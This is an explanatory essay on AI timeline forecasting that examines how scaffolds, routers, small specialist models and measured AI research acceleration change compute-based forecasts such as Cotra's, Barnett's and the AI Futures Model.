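If general models really are general, a model's results in one subject should predict its results in others. To test this, researchers make a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the columns that best separates the models. Ruan and colleagues, who predicted agents' scores from ordinary benchmarks, found that this sum accounted for about 80% of the variation among models.

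Epoch AI turned the same regularity into a scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The difficulty is that few models have taken all the same tests, and old tests become too easy for new models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) solves this with a method from educational testing, which estimates the ability of the model and the difficulty of the test together:

**Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))**

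C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α measures how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores. Epoch AI then sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130 and GPT-5's at 150.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and an α of 0.1. A model with a capability of 140 should score 50%, one at 150 should score 73%, and one at 160 should score 88%. If other tests put a new model at 150, a forecaster can predict that it will score about 73% on this benchmark without running it. The forecaster can also compare the capabilities of two models that have no tests in common, as long as other models connect the tests they took.

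The evidence that capability has one dimension is that one number fits so many scores well. The existence of the index isn't evidence, because its formula gives each model only one capability. Epoch AI looked for a second dimension in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) and found one that distinguished Anthropic's models. For their general level, these models were good at working as agents and weak at mathematics and images. A company's training choices can evidently move a model away from what its general score would predict.

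A general factor makes the single-model assumption more reasonable. In the table, the individual models that are best at mathematics also tend to be best at law, coding and science. A developer who wants the best model for one of these subjects will usually do well to start from the best general model.

But the factor doesn't explain why the scores rise together. Three companies could each train separate models for law, chemistry and code, with one spending $10 million on every model, another $100 million and the third $1 billion. A table of scores by company would have a strong general factor, because the richest company would lead in every subject, yet none of the models would be general. Real developers similarly improve their data in many subjects at once, so part of what looks like one underlying ability may result from a large budget spread over many skills.

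The models in such tables are also mostly language models, because the tests are mostly text. A network that predicts protein shapes can't take a law exam, so it is left out. Restricting a table to models that can take every test therefore excludes the strongest specialists, which are the best evidence against a single factor. Even among general models, the factor is little help in predicting skills outside the tests. In the simulated humanoid, the same models that played the piano perfectly couldn't load a washing machine.

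Finally, the index doesn't define a score at which AI would be transformative. It can show that one model is more capable than another across many subjects, but not how far either is from transforming the economy.

### Routers and orchestrators

Companies can use a general model and specialised ones together through a router, a program that assigns each request to a model. For example, when OpenAI released GPT-5 in ChatGPT in 2025, a router sent easy questions to a fast model and harder ones to a model that reasoned for longer.

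*RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) measured the savings from using a router to choose between GPT-4 and a much cheaper model. The best routers kept 95% of GPT-4's performance while cutting costs by about 85% on a conversation test, but only by 35% on school mathematics problems. The cheaper model could apparently handle most of the conversation but much less of the mathematics.

Suppose a large model costs $1 per call and a small one costs 5 cents. A task has 100 steps, 30 of which are hard. Both models always get the easy steps right. On each hard step, the large model succeeds 99% of the time and the small one 90%.

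| Who does the hard steps | Cost | Chance of finishing the task |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, which also does the easy ones | $100.00 | 74% |
| Large model, with the small one doing the rest | $33.50 | 74% |
| Small model, which also does the easy ones | $5.00 | 4% |

Routing saves two thirds of the money without lowering the chance of finishing, provided that the router recognises every hard step. If it mistakenly sends one hard step in 20 to the small model, the chance of finishing falls to about 65%. Although the small model does 70% of the work, the largest training run is no smaller.

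An orchestrator can also draw on several companies' models. Fast Company's *The AI industry's massive bet on transformer models may not be enough* describes Fugu, a product from the Tokyo company Sakana AI that coordinates models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Fugu sends each part of a task to the model it rates best for it, and tries another approach when it stops making progress. People have often had to make these choices themselves.

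Sakana AI says that Fugu beats comparable systems on tests of software engineering and graduate-level science. A more useful comparison would be with the best of its member models, given the same total computation. The possible gain depends on how differently the models fail. If two models each solve 70% of a set of problems and their failures are independent, between them they solve 91%. If they fail on exactly the same problems, combining them adds nothing. The general factor doesn't show how much failures overlap, because it describes how overall scores move together, and two models with equal scores may still miss different questions.

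In the same article, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel complains that "all these LLMs are kind of doing about the same thing". If he is right, a system like Fugu gets less variety from using several suppliers than one might expect. The models it uses are also leading general models, each produced by a very large training run. Whichever one handles the hardest step, Fugu still relies on a large model rather than replacing it with several small ones.

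### Small models for most of the work

Peter Belcak, Greg Heinrich and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia make the boldest case for small models in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025). They define a small model as one that can run on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 meant roughly under 10 billion parameters. They argue that an agent uses only a narrow range of a large model's abilities. Most of its calls to the model are for repetitive tasks, such as filling in a form, picking a tool or summarising a page, and the scaffold needs the answer in a fixed format. A small model tuned for one of these tasks may be just as reliable, at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost.

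Belcak and colleagues examined three open-source agents and estimated that small models could take over about 60% of the calls in MetaGPT, 40% in Open Operator and 70% in Cradle. They judged this from what the calls involve and didn't rebuild the agents to check. They expected that a large model would still be needed for work that requires broad reasoning, such as designing a program's architecture or recovering from an unfamiliar error.

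The share of calls is also a poor measure of how much a system depends on its largest model. A surgeon may operate for only a tenth of a patient's hospital stay, but the nurses who provide care the rest of the time can't replace the surgeon. If the 30 to 60% of calls left to the large model include the ones that decide whether a project succeeds, the agent still needs that model.

The proposed method for making the small models also depends on a large model. A company first runs its agent with a large model and records the calls. It then groups similar calls, chooses a small model for each group and tunes it on the recorded examples, sometimes by training it to imitate the large model's answers. This produces a set of cheap specialised models, each good at a job that the large model could already do. The method is a sensible way to reduce running costs and could make automation spread much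 faster, but it is less promising for getting an ability that no large model has yet.

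## What dropping the assumption does to the forecast

The four views imply different compute requirements in Cotra's calculation. If one model is a good stand-in for whatever transforms the world, the requirement stays the same. If a scaffold can make up for a weaker model, we divide the requirement by the scaffold's gain. If separately trained specialists do the work together, only the largest of their training runs counts toward the requirement. If the base model sets the limit, the requirement can't fall below the compute needed to train the weakest model that a good scaffold can make transformative.

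A lower compute requirement brings the forecast date forward by the time developers would have taken to afford the difference. That time depends on how fast the gap between required and affordable compute is closing.

### Turning a saving into years

If dropping the assumption divides the training requirement by G, and affordable computation gains g orders of magnitude a year on the requirement, then:

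**Years saved = log₁₀(G) / g**

In the 2020 forecast, the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, which adds about 0.12 orders of magnitude a year to effective compute. Better algorithms add about the same if they halve the requirement every 2.5 years, the middle of Cotra's range. Budgets that double every two years add 0.15, for a total of 0.39. Dividing the requirement by ten therefore brings the date forward by 1/0.39, or about 2.6 years. A scaffold with a compute-equivalent gain of five lowers the requirement by 0.7 orders of magnitude, which brings the date forward by about 1.8 years.

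Effective computation has grown much faster, by 10.7-fold a year according to Alexander's retrospective. That makes g about 1.03, so the same saving shifts the forecast by less than half as much time.

| Requirement divided by | Years saved at the 2020 forecast's rates | Time saved at 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 3.5 months |
| 5 | 1.8 | 8 months |
| 10 | 2.6 | 12 months |
| 100 | 5.1 | 23 months |
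| 1,000 | 7.7 | 35 months |

The dispute over base models looks smaller when measured in years. If one side thinks the weakest model that could do the job in a scaffold takes 5e33 FLOP to train and the other thinks 1e31, their dates are almost seven years apart in the 2020 forecast, but would be about two and a half years apart at recent growth rates.

The figure of 2.6 years holds only while all three trends continue. Epoch AI notes that Cotra capped spending on a training run at 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. American GDP was about $21 trillion in 2020, so budgets that started at $1 billion in 2025 would reach the cap around 2042, ten years before the median date. After that they could grow only as fast as the economy, at about 3% a year. This lowers g to 0.25, so a tenfold saving brings the date forward by almost four years. If hardware and algorithms also reached their limits,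 leaving only the 3% growth in spending, the same saving would bring it forward by 78 years. Scaffolds and specialists therefore affect the date most if progress in spending, hardware and algorithms has slowed.

Epoch AI puts the forecast's probability of transformative AI at about 8% by 2030 and 47% by 2050, an average rise of about two percentage points a year. Moving the curve 2.6 years earlier would add about five points to the probability for a typical year in between, which is a modest change for a funder who wants to know whether the chance is 10% or 40%.

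All this treats the scaffold's gain as a one-time improvement. If scaffolds kept improving, they would also change g. A gain that doubled every year would add 0.30 orders of magnitude a year. A gap of ten orders of magnitude would then close in 14 years instead of 26 at the 2020 rates, and in seven and a half years instead of just under ten at recent rates. But nobody has shown that scaffolds improve this steadily. In the test of 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold, scores didn't improve significantly.

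### A hundred specialists and who pays for them

Suppose transforming the economy takes either one model trained with 1e31 FLOP or a hundred specialists trained with 1e29 FLOP each. The total compute is the same, but at the 2020 rates somebody can afford a 1e29 run about five years before a 1e31 run.

The saving depends on how developers make the specialists:

| How developers make the hundred specialists | Largest run (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) | Years saved at 2020 rates |
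|---|---|---|---|
| Train each separately with 1e29 | 1e29 | 1e31 | 5.1 |
| Train each separately, but one needs 1e30 | 1e30 | 1.1e31 | 2.6 |
| Tune each with 1e29 from a shared model that took 1e31 | 1e31 | 2e31 | 0 |
| Tune each with 1e28 from a shared model that took 1e30 | 1e30 | 2e30 | 2.6 |

The third row has a hundred different products, but none can exist until somebody has paid for the 1e31 FLOP training run, so Cotra's anchor for that model still applies and the date doesn't change. In the last row, the date changes only because the shared model costs less to train.

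The five years in the first row also depend on somebody paying for the other 99 specialists. If a dollar buys 1e19 FLOP, each specialist costs $10 billion to train and the whole set costs $1 trillion. A hundred companies that could each afford one run could train the set at once, but one such company alone would need several years.

Suppose the company spends its yearly budget for one large run on as many specialists as it can afford. In the first year it can pay for one. At the 2020 rates, its budget buys about 2.5 times as much each year as the year before, so it has paid for 61 after five annual budgets and more than a hundred after the sixth. The sixth budget comes five years after the first, which is almost exactly how long the company would have waited to afford the single model, so splitting up the work saves it no time. Ten companies sharing the job would finish after three years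 and save about two.

Each condition is therefore reasonable in different circumstances. The largest training run determines the forecast date if many companies train their own specialists, as they might in a patchwork of agents. Total training compute matters more if one company has to train all the models, or if the companies are competing for the same limited supply of chips. Drexler's services look more like the many-company case, where dropping the assumption brings the forecast date forward the most.

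### Why a gain measured today may not reach the threshold

To use a scaffold's gain in the forecast, we have to assume that it will still apply to a model near the transformative threshold. There are several reasons to doubt this, and the simplest is that a transformative system needs many abilities at once. If a plain model needs R₁ FLOP of training for one ability and R₂ for another, and the scaffold's gains on them are G₁ and G₂, the requirement for the whole system is:

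**max(R₁/G₁, R₂/G₂, …)**

Suppose there are ten necessary abilities, and each would take a plain model 1e31 FLOP. A scaffold has a gain of 100 on nine of them but only 2 on the tenth, perhaps deciding which research question is worth pursuing. The average gain is about 90, but because all ten abilities are needed, the requirement falls only to 5e30 FLOP. At the 2020 rates, this brings the date forward by nine months, whereas a gain of 100 on all ten would bring it forward by five years. Benchmarks that report an average would not show the small gain on the tenth ability.

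The gain may also change as models improve. A scaffold might have a gain of 20 on a model trained with 1e24 FLOP and 5 on one trained with 1e26. If the gain keeps falling fourfold with every hundredfold increase in training compute, the scaffold no longer helps by 1e30. If the gain instead rises from 5 to 20 between the same two models, the same extrapolation gives 320 at 1e30, which would bring the date forward by more than six years at the 2020 rates. Both patterns are plausible. The benefit of OpenHands over a minimal scaffold shrank between two Claude models on software repairs, while elaborate scaffolds helped most with the newest models on ProgramBench.

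Extra tokens can let a weaker model match a stronger one on easy tasks but not on harder ones. In METR's tests, GPT-4o levelled off at tasks of about ten minutes however many tokens it used, while GPT-5 got past two hours. A forecaster could estimate how many extra tokens GPT-4o needs to match GPT-5 on ten-minute tasks, but no practical number seems to be enough on two-hour tasks. A scaffold that did more than repeat the model's attempts might do better, but its gains on short tasks wouldn't reliably predict its gains on long ones.

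The computation needed to run the system is another problem, because Cotra's definition requires many copies. In 2023, Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, estimated that all the AI hardware in the world could run at most about 10 million workers if each needed as much computation as a human brain. A scaffold that used 100 times as much computation per worker would cut that to 100,000. If the supply of hardware grew by 0.27 orders of magnitude a year, like the budgets in the 2020 forecast, it would take more than seven years to get back to 10 million workers. That delay could easily cancel the 2.6 years gained from a tenfold saving in training.

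This is probably too pessimistic, because running costs fall for other reasons too. If better algorithms cut the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance to a third each year, they would offset a 100-fold overhead in about four years, even without more hardware. A small workforce might also be enough if it spent its time on AI research. But a forecast that lowers the training requirement because of a scaffold should also include the scaffold's running costs, which neither of Cotra's two curves accounts for.

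### What later forecasts measure

Since 2020, forecasters have gradually moved away from estimating the requirement for one model. Davidson's 2023 takeoff model and Barnett's framework from the same year both kept a training requirement. Others have extrapolated the length of the tasks that agents can complete. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Kokotajlo, combined the two approaches in its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which it revised in August 2026.

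| Forecast | What it is about | What sets the threshold | Where a scaffold's gain appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | An economy in which AI does a growing share of the tasks | Training computation, from the biological anchors | Nowhere, unless the forecaster changes the requirement or the software efficiency |
| Barnett, 2023 | A sudden change in the world, whatever systems cause it | The size of the largest training run shortly before the change | Inside that size |
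| Task-length extrapolation | An agent | The length of task it can complete | In every measured result |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Agents that could replace a company's programmers | Task length, converted into effective computation | Inside the effective computation |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | The same agents | Mainly how much AI speeds up programmers | In the measured speedup |

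Davidson took the requirement for full automation from Cotra's anchors, divided research on AI software and hardware into many tasks, and estimated the gap in effective computation between automating 20% of them and automating all of them. As AI takes over more tasks, research speeds up and software becomes more efficient, which raises effective computation. The new level of effective computation determines how many tasks AI can do next.

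The forecast describes a whole economy in which many systems could be doing the work, but it uses a single number from a training run to determine what all of them can do. It has no separate term for scaffolds. A forecaster who thinks scaffolds help equally with every task can account for them by lowering the training requirement. If scaffolds help mostly with the easier tasks, the 20% point comes earlier while the 100% point stays where it is.

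A scaffold that helps a weak model do only some research tasks can still bring full automation forward. With Davidson's settings, full automation arrives around 2040. Barnett reports that it arrives in 2053 if we switch off the effect of partial automation on research, so that effect brings the date forward by about 13 years. A scaffold would add only a little to what partial automation can do, but letting a weak model take over some research a few years early could matter more than the direct saving in training computation.

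AI Futures Project reports that Davidson's model, with newer data on computation and algorithms, gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Epoch AI's GATE model gives 2034.

### Barnett's largest run

Barnett began by questioning the assumption, citing Drexler's argument that a set of narrow programs could change the world before any single AGI system existed. He said it wasn't obvious why anyone should care when one program acquires certain abilities. He therefore defined transformative AI by its consequences. It arrives in the first year in which the world economy or world energy use exceeds its previous peak by at least 30%, or fewer than a billion people remain alive.

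Barnett still needed a training requirement to calculate a date. His method for estimating one, the Direct Approach, assumes that a model is at least as competent as an expert if nobody can tell their work apart. A judge reads text written by either the model or a person and gradually collects evidence about which one wrote it. If each token provides 0.01 units of evidence on average and the judge needs 5, the judge needs about 500 tokens. The judge needs more tokens to identify a better model, so measurements of how models improve with training can be used to estimate how much computation a model would need to stay convincing for the length of a scientific paper. Barnett thought this would probably take less than 1e35 FLOP with 2022 algorithms.

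The calculation assumes that one model writes the text unaided. A weaker model in a scaffold that corrected its mistakes might do competent research long before its unaided writing could pass as human. Barnett accepted that the method gave an upper bound for this kind of reason. He centred his estimate on about 1e32 FLOP using 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude.

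Barnett drops the single-model assumption in a footnote, without changing the arithmetic, by defining the requirement as the size of the largest training run in the year before transformative AI arrives, if nobody deliberately delays it. The model from that run needn't be transformative by itself. If a hundred specialist models bring about the change, the requirement is the size of the largest run at the time. If a scaffold makes a weaker model good enough, the requirement is smaller.

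Dropping the assumption also makes the estimate harder to check, because one figure now combines guesses about models, scaffolds and the economy. Barnett's large standard deviation already covers some of that uncertainty. If his distribution is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, then in the year when affordable computation reaches the median requirement, dividing the requirement by ten raises the probability that the computation is sufficient from 50% to 63%. Dividing it by five raises the probability to 59%. His overall median was 2045, partly because he allowed for regulation and other delays unrelated to the number of models.

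### Extrapolating what agents can do

METR gets every result by running a model in a scaffold, so a forecast based on its task lengths is about agents, and the trend already includes whatever scaffolds have contributed. If a new scaffold doubles the length of task an agent can complete, the forecast date comes forward by one doubling time. That was about seven months on the trend from 2019 to early 2025, but would be four on a faster estimate that Kokotajlo adopted in 2026. A 50% increase would bring the date forward by about four months on the slower trend and a little over two on the faster one.

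This date should move earlier only for a scaffold improvement that goes beyond the trend or that METR's simple scaffolds leave out, not just because scaffolds have helped in the past. METR's comparison gives little reason to expect a large adjustment for commercial coding agents, since neither Claude Code nor Codex did significantly better than METR's scaffolds.

The extrapolation doesn't require a single model, but it doesn't remove the dependence on computation either. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) connects growth in task lengths to computation through the following equation:

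**dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ**

A is the level that algorithms have reached, and E is the computation researchers use for experiments. β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. If E grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows λ/β times as fast as E. Halving the growth rate of experimental computation therefore eventually halves the growth rate of algorithms.

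A general slowdown in computation would then reduce every part of g. If g halved, a tenfold scaffold gain would be worth twice as many years. But the equation also assumes that experiments, rather than researchers, limit progress. This assumption fits scaffolds poorly, because an engineer can often improve one without a large experiment. Since the task lengths come from agents in scaffolds, any such improvement has to appear in A, as if more computation had produced it.

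### The AI Futures Model

The December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model forecasts when there will be an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. By then, AI Futures Project thought task lengths were better evidence of the computation required than comparisons with the brain. The forecaster chooses the task length an Automated Coder would have to manage, and the model estimates the effective computation needed to reach it. The model then accounts for changes in the growth of computation and the workforce, and for AI speeding up its own development.

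Effective computation is the training computation a developer would need to match a system's performance using the training methods of a fixed year. If a better scaffold lets an agent finish longer tasks, the calculation treats the agent as though its model had been trained with more computation. The forecast therefore includes a compute-equivalent gain for all the scaffolding in METR's tests, without a separate estimate. This avoids counting the gain twice, but we can't use the forecast to work out how much later the date would be without scaffolds.

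Other choices affect the date more. The standard version assumes that each doubling of task length is easier than the last. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, a constant doubling time delayed the forecast date for the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. Using a doubling time of about four months brought it back to 2030. By comparison, a tenfold scaffold gain is worth about a year at recent growth rates.

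By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland, another member of the group, had moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives faster growth in task lengths as one reason. Kokotajlo had also lowered the task length that an Automated Coder must handle with 80% reliability from three years to one year. At a constant doubling time of four months, that change alone makes the forecast about six months earlier. Neither reason distinguishes the models' contribution from that of their scaffolds.

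The August 2026 revision relied even less on training computation and gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo estimated that this factor was 2, that the excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a factor of 20. On these estimates, the excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in the first half of 2028.

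Coding uplift covers everything programmers use, including the model, the scaffold, the number of agents and their own skill at managing them. If a better scaffold raised the uplift factor from 2 to 2.5 overnight, the forecast date would move about three months earlier. The measurements are weak because some of the evidence came from surveys of Anthropic employees, which Kokotajlo thought probably overestimated the effect.

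AI Futures Project also used the revenue of the leading AI company, which comes from finished products and so includes the value of any systems its customers build. Revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. But it also depends on prices and on how much computation the company sets aside for customers, so it is a less direct guide to what AI can do. The three methods gave similar dates, which made the forecasters somewhat more confident. The agreement is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence because the same people chose the settings for all three methods.

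When the group explained why its website now shows the capabilities index by default, it called the idea of training computation as a single number that determines capability "increasingly fraught". Its forecasting model still uses that number internally, assuming that each tenfold increase adds a fixed number of points to the index. The revision even gave training a larger role by simulating the leading AI model's training run, because most software improvements take effect only when somebody trains a model with them. A scaffold can improve an existing model, so its benefits needn't wait for a training run.

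### From a requirement to a measured acceleration

By November 2026, some forecasters had begun to reason from how much AI was already speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. It was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the change, so a forecast based only on the size of training runs would have missed it.

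In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this meant AI had progressed about 1.7 times faster. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the probability of an acceleration that large by November below 4%. They all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed development. They define this milestone as the point when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human researchers without AI.

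The milestone concerns a company's whole research effort, which could use thousands of copies of one model, several models or a large collection of specialised agents. One calculation kept only the runs of the AI Futures Model that matched the measured acceleration, and gave a median date of February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. None of these methods requires an estimate of how much compute it would take to train one transformative model, although the filtered runs still use effective compute in their calculations.

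Cotra (2026) reasoned similarly in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She judged that Anthropic had probably already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. If the acceleration compounds, she wrote, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Her 2020 forecast depended on how much computation it took to train one model, while this argument depends on how much a company's existing AI systems can speed up the development of the next ones.

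These forecasts depend heavily on one company and on evidence that outsiders can't examine. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The field's recent growth was 10.7-fold a year. If growth across the whole field sped up by the same factor, a tenfold scaffold gain would equal about eleven months of progress at 1.1 times and four months at 2.9 times.
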